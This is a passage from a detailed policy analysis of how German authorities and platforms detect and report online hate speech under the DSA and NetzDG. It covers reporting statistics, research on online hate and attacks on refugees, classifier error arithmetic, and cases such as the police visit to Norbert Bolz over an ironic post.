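The ZMI still receives reports, though only about a tenth as many as planned, and most come from organisations that report voluntarily. In the second quarter of 2025, the reporting centres Hessen gegen Hetze and REspect! and the state media authorities supplied 6,073 of its 6,241 reports. Hessen gegen Hetze alone sent 4,312. The remaining 168 included companies' reports under the DSA.

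REspect! is also a "trusted flagger" under the DSA, a status for organisations with expertise in recognising illegal content, whose notices platforms must handle first. It gained the status in October 2024 and began submitting notices in January 2025, after setting up reporting channels with each platform. It reports to the police separately. Of the 21,813 cases people brought to it in 2025, REspect! judged 4,677 (21%) to be criminally relevant and passed them to the BKA, according to its *TF Bericht 2025* (2026).

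In the same year, the BLM sent the ZMI 60 cases with KIVI's help, compared with REspect!'s 4,677 posts. Other media authorities may send more, and the BLM sends its Bavarian cases straight to prosecutors. Still, the figures suggest that people who notice and report posts remain a much larger source of cases than automatic scanning.

### What Article 18 requires

Article 18 of the DSA applies to hosting services, meaning companies that store what their users post or upload. If a company becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which state that is, it must inform the authorities where it is based or has its legal representative,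 or the EU police agency Europol, or both.

Hate speech as such does not trigger the duty. The table shows how Article 18 would probably apply to several posts in Germany.

| Content | Probably a crime in Germany? | Must the company report it under Article 18? |
|---|---|---|
| "My new neighbour is Romanian, but he's surprisingly honest." | No | No |
| A public denial of the Holocaust | Yes | Usually not, unless it also threatens someone |
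| A post calling Romanians subhuman | Yes, if it meets the conditions of section 130 | Usually not |
| A call to burn down a house where Romanian families live | Yes | Yes |
| A credible threat to kill a former partner | Yes | Yes, although it isn't hate speech |

The hardest cases fall between the third post and the fourth. "Somebody should do something about that house" may be a complaint about noise or a hint that readers should attack it. A company might need to know about earlier posts, recent attacks in the area and the author's followers to decide whether anyone is in danger.

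The DSA doesn't list the crimes that must be reported. Its introductory text gives human trafficking, terrorist offences and the sexual abuse of children only as examples. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Art und Anzahl der dem Bundeskriminalamt gemeldeten Straftaten* (2025), the German government's first annual count of these reports, calls the DSA article very vague. Parliament asked for the count partly so that the EU would have data for a clearer definition.

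Companies don't have to look for such crimes, because the DSA rules out a general duty to monitor what users post. Article 18 applies only once a company is aware of something suspicious. A moderator who reads the call to burn down the house clearly makes the company aware of it. It is less certain whether a high classifier score is enough. If it were, the companies that scanned most thoroughly would have the most to report, and some might scan less as a result.

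### What companies reported to the BKA

Germany has named the BKA as the recipient of these reports. The BKA checks whether a report is relevant to the police, works out which local authority is responsible and forwards it. The duty to report applied to the largest platforms from 25 August 2023, but the first report arrived only in October 2023. The duty applied to all other hosting services from 17 February 2024.

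The BKA received 16 direct reports in 2023 and 1,773 in 2024. Only 95 of these 1,789 reports came from the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One sentence in the government's account dates all 95 to 2024, but its chart and totals show 13 in 2023 and 82 in 2024.

Three German companies sent 87% of all direct reports. The chat community Knuddels sent 752, the hosting company Hetzner 403 and Deutscher Chat 396. The 25 platforms and search engines in the largest class averaged fewer than four reports each over 15 months.

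Of the 2024 reports, 1,258 (71%) were relevant to the police and 515 were not. The relevant reports were 1,244 suspected crimes and 14 suicide warnings, which companies send because a life is in danger, even though no crime has occurred. The 71% share is much higher than any classifier in the earlier tests would achieve on an ordinary stream of posts, but the comparison is unfair to the classifiers because companies choose what to report and most of these cases involve a different kind of crime.

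Even when a report was relevant, the BKA often could not identify the local authority responsible for it. In 2024, it did so for 64%. This percentage fits the report's other figures only if it means 807 of the 1,258 relevant reports. On that reading, fewer than half of the 1,773 original reports were both relevant and traceable to a local authority. The Bundesregierung blames the quality of the reports, which differed considerably in structure and often lacked information the police needed.

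Hate speech made up very little of what companies sent. The BKA assigned 1,253 of the reports from both years to a criminal offence, and 1,046 of these concerned sexual offences against children and young people. Another 71 fell under the criminal code's chapter on public order, which includes incitement (section 130) but also other offences, such as threatening to commit certain serious crimes. Even if all 71 were for incitement, they would make up less than 6% of the suspected crimes. Only five reports were for insult.

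### Why the largest platforms sent so few reports

US law requires companies to report sexual abuse of children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that passes cases to police abroad. Germany also counts these reports under Article 18, but lists them separately from the 95 direct reports.

| Reports reaching the BKA | Largest platforms and search engines | Other hosting services |
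|---|---|---|
| Direct, October to December 2023 | 13 | 3 |
| Direct, 2024 | 82 | 1,691 |
| Through NCMEC, October to December 2023 | 35,724 | 12,051 |
| Through NCMEC, 2024 | 127,359 | 80,094 |

In 2024 the largest platforms sent more than 1,500 reports through NCMEC for every one they sent directly, so they clearly have the staff and software to report crimes at scale. The American duty covers a specific group of offences and has one recipient, whereas Article 18 leaves companies to decide what counts as a threat and where to report it. The government suggests that both differences may help explain the low number of direct reports.

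The type of crime also affects how many reports companies make. A company can recognise a known abuse image by comparing files, and the image is illegal whatever the uploader meant by it. A sentence that might incite violence has to be judged in context. A clearer version of Article 18 would probably produce more reports, but still far fewer than NCMEC receives.

The figures of 95 and 1,694 also overstate the gap between large and small companies, because most of the direct reports concerned sexual offences against minors, which the largest platforms already report through NCMEC. Excluding those offences, all companies together directly reported only 207 suspected crimes in 15 months. The count misses some reports because companies may contact a different German authority or write to the BKA without mentioning Article 18.

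Even so, the number is low compared with what people post. The Twitter audit estimated that users posted about 11,000 violent hateful tweets in eight languages on a single day in 2022. Most had no connection with Germany, and many would not have justified a report under Article 18. But a few direct reports per platform in more than a year still suggest that some companies didn't notice serious threats or didn't report them. The government also says that the largest companies may not be complying adequately.

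Holger Münch, the president of the BKA, has called for tougher rules and fines. According to heise online's *BKA*, the BKA itself can't fine a platform for failing to report. Fines would encourage companies to report more, but without a clearer list of crimes, they might also send more posts that are useless to the police. In 2024, when the BKA couldn't fine them, 29% of direct reports were already irrelevant.

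### When the police ask companies to remove posts

The BKA also finds posts itself and asks companies to remove those it considers criminal, including terrorist propaganda. It sent about 29,792 such requests in 2025, up from 17,045 in 2024 and 7,240 in 2023, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Companies can refuse, but they complied with more than 90% of the requests.

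For terrorist content, the BKA can issue a binding order under a separate EU regulation, and the company has one hour to block access. The BKA issued 245 of these orders in 2025, about half as many as the year before, and 203 went to companies outside Germany. Companies failed to carry out only 0.8% of the orders, or about two. The BKA received objections to six orders, and all six succeeded. Some of the other 239 may also have been wrong, since a person whose post disappears may not know how to object or may not think it worthwhile.

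These requests and orders are meant to make a post inaccessible, whereas a report under Article 18 gives the police information about a possible crime and the person behind it. Removal can also conflict with reporting, because investigators may have little to work with if a platform deletes a threat before anyone has saved the text, the link and the account details.

Münch said that removed Islamist material quickly returned through new accounts, and that the BKA could not tell whether its deletion work was reducing the amount online or only slowing its spread.

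### Users of AI chatbots

Companies that run chatbots can also look for signs of extremism in what their users type. A racist message to a chatbot will rarely be public incitement, because nobody else normally sees it. But a user who describes a plan to attack a mosque may be dangerous, so the company has to judge the threat to other people rather than how hateful the words are.

Detection can lead to an offer of support instead of a report to the police. ThroughLine, a contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is developing a tool in New Zealand to detect chatbot users who show violent extremist tendencies and direct them to support from people and a specialised chatbot. The tool was still in testing in April 2026, according to the OECD's *New Zealand Develops AI Tool to Redirect Extremist Users to Deradicalization Support* (2026), another machine-written database entry.

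A wrong flag in such a system does much less harm than a wrong report to the police. A history student who asks about Nazi propaganda might receive an unwanted offer of help, which is annoying but easy to ignore. The company can therefore use a lower threshold and reach more people early. An offer of support may be too little for someone who is about to attack, so the company still needs a separate, much stricter rule for deciding when to call the police.

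## What is gained by monitoring, and what do missed posts cost?

Automatic detection lets a small staff find far more hateful posts than they could by reading alone, and makes it possible to estimate how much hate speech there is. There is less evidence of other benefits. A German law that pushed platforms to delete hateful posts seems to have prevented some attacks on refugees, but no published study appears to show that reporting automatically detected posts to the police leads to convictions or deters anyone.

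### The case for automatic detection

Supporters of monitoring first point to the volume of posts. UKRI says online hate has outgrown traditional moderation and policing, and the Twitter audit supports that. Reading every tweet from the single day it covered, at 100 tweets an hour, would take about 470,000 people working eight hours each. Software can at least narrow the search. Sometimes a short list of accounts is enough, because a few people write much of the material. *Hate in the Machine* (Williams, Burnap and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis in which 6% of users had produced about half of the anti-Muslim hate speech.

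Investigators' time is also a limit. The nine investigators in Lower Saxony's online hate unit handle about 3,500 cases a year, or nearly 400 each, according to CBS News. They already receive hundreds of tips a month. If software doubled that number, the same nine investigators would have to drop more cases or spend less time on each.

Another argument is that software finds crimes nobody reports. Christoph Hebbecker, a German prosecutor, told Deutsche Telekom that many people don't report hateful comments and that too few know the authorities punish them. British figures also suggest underreporting. Nearly half of UK internet users said in a 2018 survey that they had seen hateful content online in the past year, but police in England and Wales marked only 1,605 hate crimes as online offences in 2017/18. Most of what people saw was probably lawful, and Williams and colleagues warn that police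 forces marked online offences inconsistently, but the gap is too wide for those two reasons to explain all of it.

In Germany, this argument applies mainly to incitement, because a prosecution for insult usually needs a complaint from the victim. Hebbecker's own remedy is to inform people and make reporting easier. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the project "Tracking instead of just deleting" gives media companies a shared online channel for reporting hateful comments to the authorities.

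Software that scans continuously can also save evidence by copying a post, its time and the account name before the author or the platform deletes it. This matters most for posts that disappear quickly. About 80% of the hateful tweets in the Twitter audit were still online five months later, so there was no rush to copy most of them. A copy doesn't identify an anonymous author, and the internet provider's records may expire while the post waits for review. Nobody seems to have published a count of cases that automatic copying saved.

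Software only partly spares staff disturbing material. Someone who reads 200 tweets a day from the top 3.2% of a ranked list would see about nine hateful ones daily, compared with one every two days in an unsorted stream. Software therefore makes the work more productive but more unpleasant. Blurring images helps until a reviewer has to look at one to decide whether it breaks the law. Software more clearly reduces exposure for staff who would otherwise search extremist channels by hand.

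The most ambitious claim for monitoring is that it can give early warning of hate crime. Cardiff University's *Increase in online hate speech leads to more crimes against minorities* presents the dashboard used by the UK police hub as a way to "pre-empt outbreaks of hate crime on the streets". UKRI points to the 2024 riots that followed the killings in Southport, when online hate was visibly spilling over into violence. UKRI's account describes monitoring before and after the riots but doesn't mention any warning that changed what the police did.

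The far-right attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 shows how little time there can be to stop an attack once it is announced. The attacker announced it on 8chan, a forum with almost no moderation, and broadcast it live on Facebook for 17 minutes. The first user report reached Facebook after the twelfth minute. A program that monitored 8chan might have found the announcement sooner, since the attacker wrote openly that an attack was coming. But the police would still have needed to find the attacker within minutes.

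### Hateful tweets and hate crime in London

Warnings about places are easier to test than warnings about people. Williams and colleagues divided London into 4,720 small areas and compared hateful tweets with police records in each area over eight months in 2013 and 2014. They used 21.7 million tweets with a location and 6,572 racially or religiously aggravated offences. A classifier marked 294,361 of the tweets (1.4%) as hateful towards people because of their race or religion. The standard was broad, since the people who labelled the training tweets only had to decide whether a text was offensive or antagonistic in terms of race or religion.

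Areas with more hateful tweets had more of these offences, even after the researchers accounted for unemployment, education, age and the share of residents from ethnic minorities. This could be because busy areas have more of both. A stricter test compared each area with itself in different months, so permanent differences between areas couldn't explain the result. In that test, each additional hateful tweet in a month was associated with about 0.09% more offences.

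The strictest version also accounted for the total number of tweets and let the link between hateful tweets and offences vary with the minority share of the population. It found no clear link in areas where few residents belonged to a minority. In areas where half the residents did, the estimates imply that 100 additional hateful tweets in a month go with about 14% more offences. This pattern is plausible because racist attacks require potential victims nearby.

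(The article itself states that a hundred more tweets would go with a 0.4% rise in harassment. But the ratio it reports, 1.004, means 0.4% for each tweet.)

These figures are too small for police to use in deciding where to go. An average area had eight hateful tweets a month and 1.4 offences over the eight months. If it had a hundred more hateful tweets every month and 14% more offences, the increase would amount to one additional offence in about three and a half years. Small increases add up across a city, so the link may still matter for understanding hate crime in London as a whole.

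The study also can't show that the tweets caused the offences. The researchers matched tweets and crimes by month, so an attack may have come before the tweets about it. A local dispute could also cause both. Williams and colleagues write that a causal claim "would stretch the data beyond their limits" and think it unlikely that online hate causes offline crime on its own. Cardiff University and UKRI are less careful in later summaries. Cardiff's headline presents online hate speech as leading to crimes, and UKRI describes spikes in online hate as "closely followed" by crimes in the same area.

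Police records are an imperfect measure too. UKRI and the Academy of Social Sciences both cite a 252% rise in recorded hate crime in England and Wales between 2012 and 2023. A survey that asks people about crimes, including those they didn't report, covers part of that period. Recorded hate crimes rose by 123% between 2012/13 and 2017/18, but the survey's estimate of all hate crime kept falling. Its estimate for race and religion rose only slightly, from 112,000 a year to 117,000. Better reporting and recording therefore probably explain much of the increase in recorded hate crime.

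### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Stronger evidence of a causal link comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) examined 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks from January 2015. Most were damage to refugee housing, but 534 were assaults and 225 were arson attacks. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party, and estimated how many residents of each municipality used that page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks increased more in municipalities with more users of the page.

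That pattern might not be caused by Facebook, because people in towns with many AfD supporters on Facebook may also react more strongly to news about refugees. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at times when people couldn't use Facebook. In the roughly nine weeks with major Facebook outages, more posts about refugees were no longer associated with more attacks in the high-usage towns. The link also disappeared in towns with a severe local internet outage. The outages had nothing to do with local attitudes to refugees, so they work almost like an experiment.

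Other checks fit this explanation. The result held when the researchers measured general Facebook use by the number of local users of Nutella's German page, whose fans have no obvious political leaning. It weakened in weeks when football or the Brexit vote dominated the news. AfD posts about the European Union or Muslims didn't predict attacks on refugees.

There were only nine weeks of Facebook outages, local outages were rare, and most towns in the dataset had no attack in most weeks. Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spreads hostility that has other causes and pushes some people into violence, not that it creates hatred "out of thin air". Not every kind of hostile online activity predicts violence. *Conspiracy to Commit* (2025) compared online searches for conspiracy theories with reported hate crimes and found no significant relationship for most of the theories.

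If exposure to hateful posts is what matters, reporting them to the police will not have the same effect as the outage, which stopped everyone in town from seeing them. A reported post stays visible until the platform or its author removes it.

### What happened when platforms had to delete more

Germany's Network Enforcement Act let researchers study removal directly. From 2018, platforms with more than two million users in Germany could be fined up to €50 million for failing to remove illegal hateful posts promptly after users reported them. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compares the periods before and after the law took effect in late 2017.

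Tweets about refugees became less toxic, as measured by Perspective. Among users whose earlier tweets were in the most toxic quarter, average toxicity fell by about 19%, compared with other users. For followers of the AfD it fell by about 5%. The researchers could collect only tweets that were still online, so part of the drop comes from missing tweets. Some users may also have become more careful.

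The study measured violence using 10,080 anti-refugee incidents in the same 4,466 municipalities. Where the AfD's Facebook page had one standard deviation more users per resident, or about three more per 10,000, the number of incidents fell by a further 1% after the law. Trends had been similar before the law. Places with many AfD voters, as opposed to Facebook users, had relatively more incidents after the law, which makes it less likely that the fall occurred because the end of the refugee crisis calmed right-wing areas in general.

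The 1% is approximate because the researchers applied a mathematical transformation to the counts, and results on that scale don't convert precisely into percentages when counts are very low. Most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters. The figure is also a difference between places, so it doesn't show how many attacks the law prevented in the country as a whole.

To estimate a national total, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose hate crime had followed Germany's before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this mix. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and Lithuania alone makes up 55% of the mix. The estimate changed little when the researchers left out individual countries, but it is still a weaker basis for policy than the comparison between municipalities.

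In a large household survey, social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve after the law compared with those of non-users. The researchers suspect instead that the law made attacks harder to organise online, because the estimated effect was twice as large for incidents with several attackers. That evidence is weak, since they knew the number of attackers in only 9% of cases. Incidents with several attackers were also more common among those cases, so one would expect a larger absolute fall in them.

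None of this tests automatic detection or reports to the police. The law relied on users to report posts to platforms, and it required deletion. Germany added the duty to report suspected crimes only in 2021, after the period studied. Müller and Schwarz's more recent summary, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), is also about moderation. It recommends clear, narrow rules based on existing law and suggests that language models could soften hateful posts instead of deleting them.

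The public also distinguishes between removal and punishment. In a survey described by the University of Mannheim, more than 95% of respondents supported platform restrictions on extreme hate speech, but a third of the German respondents opposed far-reaching sanctions for it, and Americans were evenly split.

Some prevention doesn't involve reporting posts to the police. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had previously engaged with ethnic hate speech. For 20 weeks, some of them received videos in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance. Hateful content fell by 2.5% to 5.5%, and about three quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months. The effect is modest, but the evidence for it is better than for any claim about reporting posts to the police.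 UKRI cites reductions of "up to 65%" in negative interactions for AI-written replies from Nisien.ai, a HateLab spin-off, but those figures come from test environments.

### Do reports lead to convictions or deter people?

German police counted 10,732 criminal hate posts in 2024, up from 2,411 in 2021, according to Brussels Signal's *German police conduct 13th Day of Action against online ‘hate’* (2026), an article critical of these prosecutions. The ZMI opened between those two years, and reporting centres began sending it thousands of posts. Part of the increase therefore comes from more posts reaching the police, and the counts don't show how many people were convicted.

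Prosecutors have also built up capacity. Bavaria has had a hate speech commissioner since 2020 and has special units at all 22 of its public prosecutors' offices, according to Bayerische Justiz. The offices count new hate speech investigations each year, according to the justice ministry's answer to the state parliament (Bayerischer Landtag, 2026), but an investigation may end without a charge. Measuring the benefit of detection would require a study that follows posts found by software, separately from those reported by people, until a prosecutor or court closes each case. No such study from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist.

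The outcomes of removal requests are much easier to follow than those of criminal cases. Jugendstiftung Baden-Württemberg, the foundation behind the reporting centre REspect!, publishes results for each platform in *REspect im Netz Kennzahlen 2025* (2026). Platforms removed or restricted 1,268 of the 1,576 posts it asked them to take down in 2025, or 80%. X complied with 73% of requests and Facebook with 84%, while Telegram responded to none of its 15. A platform can answer a removal request in days, but a criminal case has to pass through the ZMI, a local police force and a prosecutor, so the organisation that found the post may never learn how the case ended.

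The available research suggests that many cases run into difficulties. KFN's *Reminder* (2025) summarises a German criminological study of hate crime prosecutions, which found continuing problems in the investigations and problems in how courts apply the rule that a hateful motive counts towards a heavier sentence.

Evidence of deterrence is even scarcer. Stahel and Weingartner (2024), in *Can Legal Sanctions Reduce Cyberviolence?*, interviewed people in Switzerland who had faced legal action for offensive or defamatory Facebook comments about two women in public life, and who had paid between $300 and $1,200. All of them said they now posted less and chose their words more carefully, mainly because of the possible costs.

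Only four of the roughly 70 people invited took part, and they may have been the most regretful. The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked the participants' later comments. The interviews also suggest a limit to deterrence, because the four had posted on impulse. One said he had not thought about the consequences "for a second". People who don't think about punishment when they post are hard to deter, even if punishment changes their behaviour afterwards. Stahel and Weingartner conclude that researchers know very little about whether legal sanctions work against online abuse.

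Evidence may be lacking partly because developers rarely say what their software is for. *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) examined 49 highly cited papers on hate speech and related subjects. Only about 15% clearly described a practical use. The most common type of paper presented a way to identify hateful content but didn't specify who would act on the results. Developers can't test whether their software helps its users if they haven't decided who those users are, such as moderators or prosecutors.

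### What a missed post costs

The worst missed post is a threat that someone carries out. In 2015 Walter Lübcke, a regional politician in Germany, defended the admission of refugees. For about four years, people with far-right views insulted him online and incited others to kill him, a prosecutor told CBS News. In 2019 a far-right extremist shot him dead. Germany then expanded its specialised units for investigating online hate speech, and it now has 16.

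Better detection software might not have saved Lübcke. The calls to kill him were public for years, so finding them was probably not the main difficulty. The authorities would have had to decide which of the people posting them were dangerous, and the killer may not have been one of those people. Software can find threats for investigators, but it doesn't show which ones are serious, and very few of the roughly 11,000 violent hateful tweets a day in the Twitter audit can have led to an attack.

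The loss from a missed post therefore depends on what the authorities would have done with it. They lose little if they couldn't have identified the author, but more if the post is a credible threat with a name and an address. Average recall can be high even when the system misses many such threats. In the example of a million posts, 80% recall leaves 580 hateful posts undetected. If recall is the same for violent posts, 50 of the 580 are calls for violence or threats. An operator who wants to prevent attacks should measure recall on those posts separately and accept more wrong flags for them than for insults.

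Posts that stay online can also drive people out of public debate. Williams and colleagues point out that people can know they belong to a threatened group without having been attacked themselves. There is some indirect evidence from Germany that such posts keep people away. After the German deletion law took effect, the number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany rose by about 8% relative to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia and to the same sites in other countries. Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that stricter moderation made the platforms more attractive.

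The figure comes from estimated web traffic for only seven sites, and something else may have made social media more popular in Germany at the time. It also doesn't show that the new users belonged to the groups under attack. If the explanation is right, the benefit came from removing posts, so a police report that leaves racist replies online doesn't help someone who leaves Facebook because of them.

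Missed posts are spread unevenly across the population. On Turkish tweets, the best tool in the Twitter audit ranked hateful posts only four times better than chance, compared with about fifty times for German. A monitoring office in Germany that relied on this tool could find a German call to burn down a family's house and miss an equally dangerous call in Turkish.

A gap in detection rates between languages can also be hard to see from the number of confirmed posts. Suppose two languages each have 2,900 hateful posts per million, and the software finds 80% of them in one language but only 20% in the other. After staff have checked the flags, the office has 2,320 confirmed posts per million in the first language and 580 in the second. Hate speech seems four times as common in the first language, so a manager might assign more staff to it and leave the second covered even less well.

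### Why statistics tolerate errors that reports do not

A statistician can correct a total without knowing which posts the software got wrong. The correction starts from the share of posts that the software flags. This flag rate q consists of the hateful posts it finds and the harmless ones it flags by mistake. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f:

q = r·b + f·(1 − b)

Solving for b gives the true share of hateful posts:

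b = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the million-post example, the software had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it flagged 12,291 posts, or 1.2291%. The formula gives (0.012291 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.0029, or 0.29%. This equals the true share of hateful posts, even though four out of five flags were wrong.

The estimate is fragile because it depends on knowing the error rates. The next table shows how it changes if the operator has the same 12,291 flags but assumes different rates.

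| Assumed recall | Assumed false positive rate | Estimated share of hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.29% (correct) |
| 60% | 1.0% | 0.39% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 0.54% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.04% |

A large error in the assumed recall changes the estimate by a third, but an error of only 0.2 percentage points in the assumed false positive rate nearly doubles it or reduces it almost to zero. If the operator assumed a false positive rate of 1.3%, the estimate would be negative. An operator would have to measure the false positive rate on more than 700,000 harmless posts to get within a tenth of the true figure this way.

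Checking the flagged posts takes much less work. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen flags, about 19% will be correct, give or take 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying that share by the flag rate and dividing by recall gives a base rate between about 0.25% and 0.33%. Recall is harder to estimate, because the missed posts are among those the software didn't flag. In this example, only about one unflagged post in 1,700 is hateful, so staff would have to read a great many unflagged posts to find even a few dozen hateful ones.

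In the London study, the estimated share of hateful tweets can depend heavily on which error rates are assumed to hold for all the tweets. The classifier had a precision of 89% and a recall of 69% on labelled tweets. If both figures had held for all the tweets, about 1.7% would have been hateful, slightly more than the 1.4% it flagged. But precision is lower when hateful tweets are rarer. If a tenth of the labelled tweets were hateful, the classifier's false positive rate on them was about 0.9%. If that rate and the recall had held for all the tweets, only 0.6% would have been hateful, and roughly 70% of the tweets that the study counted as hateful would not have been.

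A comparison can still be useful despite errors of this size if they affect both sides equally. The Nigerian trial assigned the videos at random, so the software should have misjudged posts from both groups about equally often before the campaign began. Wrong flags would mostly have made the effect look smaller than it was. A comparison between two languages can mislead because the software may be much less accurate in one of them.

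Individual reports can't be corrected this way, because the formula shows that about 9,971 of the 12,291 flags are wrong but not which ones. If an authority passed all 12,291 posts to the police, correcting the statistics later wouldn't help the people whose posts were wrongly flagged.

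## What happens when a lawful post is reported?

When a lawful post reaches the police, its author can become a suspect, and officers may arrive with a search warrant before any court has ruled on the post. In the best-documented German and British cases, the first report seems to have come from a person rather than software.

### How a report can be wrong

Sometimes the software misclassifies a lawful post. For example, someone quotes the claim that Jews are born greedy in order to reject it, a classifier gives the post a high hate speech score, and a hurried reviewer reports it to the authorities. Better software or a less hurried reviewer would have prevented that report.

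In other cases the reviewer misjudges the law, for instance by reporting the post that calls a Romanian neighbour surprisingly honest as incitement. Only better legal training would prevent such mistakes.

Competent lawyers also disagree about whether some posts are lawful. A prosecutor may investigate such a post for a year and then close the case, or a court may acquit the author. It seems harsh to call the report a mistake, since the person who made it needed only a reasonable suspicion, but the author goes through the same investigation whether or not the report was a mistake.

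Official records rarely show whether prosecutors closed a case because the post was lawful or for another reason, such as being unable to identify the author. Berlin's prosecutors register the legal provision under which they close a case but not the reason, according to Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Meinungsfreiheit unter Druck* (2025), the state justice ministry's answer to a member of parliament. The ministry therefore can't say how many cases were closed because the post was ironic or satirical. The register also lists whoever contacted a reporting centre instead of the centre itself, so nobody can use it to work out how often prosecutors close cases that a centre reported.

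### From a police file to a search

When a post is anonymous, the police usually first identify its author using data from the platform and the internet provider, and the author normally isn't told when this happens. An IP address identifies only the person who pays for the connection, so in a shared flat the first suspect may not have written the post.

Many cases stop because investigators can't identify a suspect. In 2024 Berlin's prosecutors registered 4,006 proceedings for hate crimes committed online, and about half of them (2,042) had no known suspect. A person who posts lawful but borderline remarks under a real name is therefore easier to investigate than someone who makes threats from an anonymous account.

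Once the police have a name, they may write to the suspect and ask for a statement. Prosecutors can also apply for a search warrant, and German law doesn't require them to hear the suspect first. Someone who could easily have explained that a post was a joke may get the chance only after officers arrive.

A search warrant needs a factual basis. A regional court in Arnsberg held in August 2025 that an anonymous letter without solid facts can't justify a home search, because such letters always carry a risk of false accusation (Woring, 2025, *Durchsuchung einer Wohnung*). That rule probably gives little protection to someone who posts publicly. A link and a screenshot let the prosecutor confirm that the post exists, even if the sender is anonymous, though they don't settle whether the words are a crime.

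If the police seize a phone or laptop, they also take the owner's photographs, work and private messages, including messages from other people. The suspect may also need a lawyer. The German state normally covers an acquitted defendant's necessary legal costs, but a suspect whose case the prosecutor closes before any charge usually has to pay the lawyer themselves, although early closure is better for the suspect in almost every other way.

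Publicity about an investigation can do harm that closing the case doesn't undo. The Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to hear a complaint from an AfD politician in Berlin whose property the police had searched on suspicion of incitement. The police carried out the search nearly two and a half months after a judge had ordered it, around the time the politician was nominated for office, and the press learned of it. The court still considered the search proportionate, given that the investigation had already been public knowledge for five months.

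Nobody knows how often a post leads to a search in Berlin or Hesse, because prosecutors there don't record searches in a countable form. Hesse's interior ministry also says it has no information on cases run by prosecutors in other states (Hessischer Landtag, *Arbeitsweise und Verhältnismäßigkeit der Meldestelle „Hessen gegen Hetze“ im Lichte aktueller Vorgänge*). About 90% of the posts that people report to its centre have no link to Hesse, so the ministry doesn't know about most of the consequences. The main evidence therefore comes from individual cases.

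### The warrant for Norbert Bolz

In January 2024, the left-wing newspaper taz posted an article about resistance to the AfD with the line "Germany awakens". Norbert Bolz, a German media scholar and newspaper commentator, replied on X, "A good translation for 'woke': Germany, wake up!" (as quoted in English in Brussels Signal's *Berlin police raid prominent writer's home over old post mocking wokeness*, 2025). In German, the taz line differs by one letter from "Deutschland erwache!", a Nazi party slogan from the 1920s, and Bolz was joking that the newspaper had nearly used the slogan itself.

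Section 86a of the criminal code makes it an offence to use the symbols of unconstitutional organisations, including Nazi slogans. The post doesn't attack anyone for a group characteristic, so it isn't hate speech in the sense used here, and Berlin's prosecutors didn't file it as a hate crime.

The post still went through the system built for hate speech. The reporting centre Hessen gegen Hetze forwarded it to the BKA, according to The European Conservative's *German Scholar's Home Raided Over Ironic Tweet*, an article hostile to the centre. The Berlin ministry confirms that the ZMI then notified Berlin. Prosecutors there decided they had grounds for suspicion and applied for a warrant, which the Tiergarten district court issued.

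As far as the public record goes, a person made the first report. A motion in the Hessischer Landtag, Hesse's state parliament, describes the post as "gemeldet" (reported) through the centre's portal. According to HessenGegenHetze (2024), the centre assesses and documents posts that victims and witnesses send in, anonymously if they prefer. None of the official answers mentions detection software. It is not public who reported this post or how that person came across it.

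Four police officers came to Bolz's home on 23 October 2025, some 21 months after the post. The warrant allowed Bolz to avert a search by letting the officers look at the X profile and photograph it. Bolz did so, and they neither searched the rooms nor took any devices. The visit was much milder than newspaper reports of a home search suggested, but someone who had made a joke still had to choose between showing the police an X profile and having them search the flat.

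In *Nazi stuff sacred* (2026), the writers' association PEN Berlin argues that the reporting centre, the BKA, the prosecutors and the court all missed the irony. The ministry's answer makes this doubtful for the prosecutors and the court. The prosecutors had put the taz article in the file, and the ministry says that they took it into account. They relied on decisions of Berlin's highest criminal court, the latest from 2024, under which using a Nazi symbol goes unpunished only if the user's critical attitude is "clearly recognisable".

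Under that test, recognizing the joke isn't enough to establish that the post was legal. Bolz was plainly mocking the newspaper, but his post doesn't openly criticize the Nazis. One could answer that the mockery works only because everybody knows how vile the slogan is. This looks like an arguable legal question, which neither a person nor a machine could settle by understanding the post better. A separate question is whether the police needed to visit the author of a public post to investigate it. The ministry says that prosecutors always consider proportionality and that the option of averting the search was part of this.

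By 13 November 2025, Bolz had not challenged the warrant. The ministry does not say whether he was charged or the case was closed, and PEN Berlin's March 2026 statement gives no outcome.

### Similar cases, with and without software

Munich prosecutors later opened a case against the journalist Jan Fleischhauer over the same slogan. He had asked in a podcast whether the AfD's new youth organisation was called "Generation Hope" or "Generation Germany Awake". Fleischhauer was criticising the far right itself, so the argument that the target of the criticism is unclear seems weaker than in the Bolz case.

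The historian Rainer Zitelmann shared a picture of Hitler promising to attack nobody else in return for Czechoslovakia, next to one of Vladimir Putin making the same promise about Ukraine. Somebody filed a complaint through the Berlin police's online portal because Hitler's armband showed a swastika. The police invited Zitelmann to respond in writing and passed the file to prosecutors. They carried out no search, and the legal assessment was still open in late March 2026, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Meinungsfreiheit erneut unter Druck* (2026). The law exempts uses of banned symbols that serve civic education, art, research or reporting on history. The person who complained looked for the symbol and ignored the message around it, and a simple image filter would probably make the same mistake.

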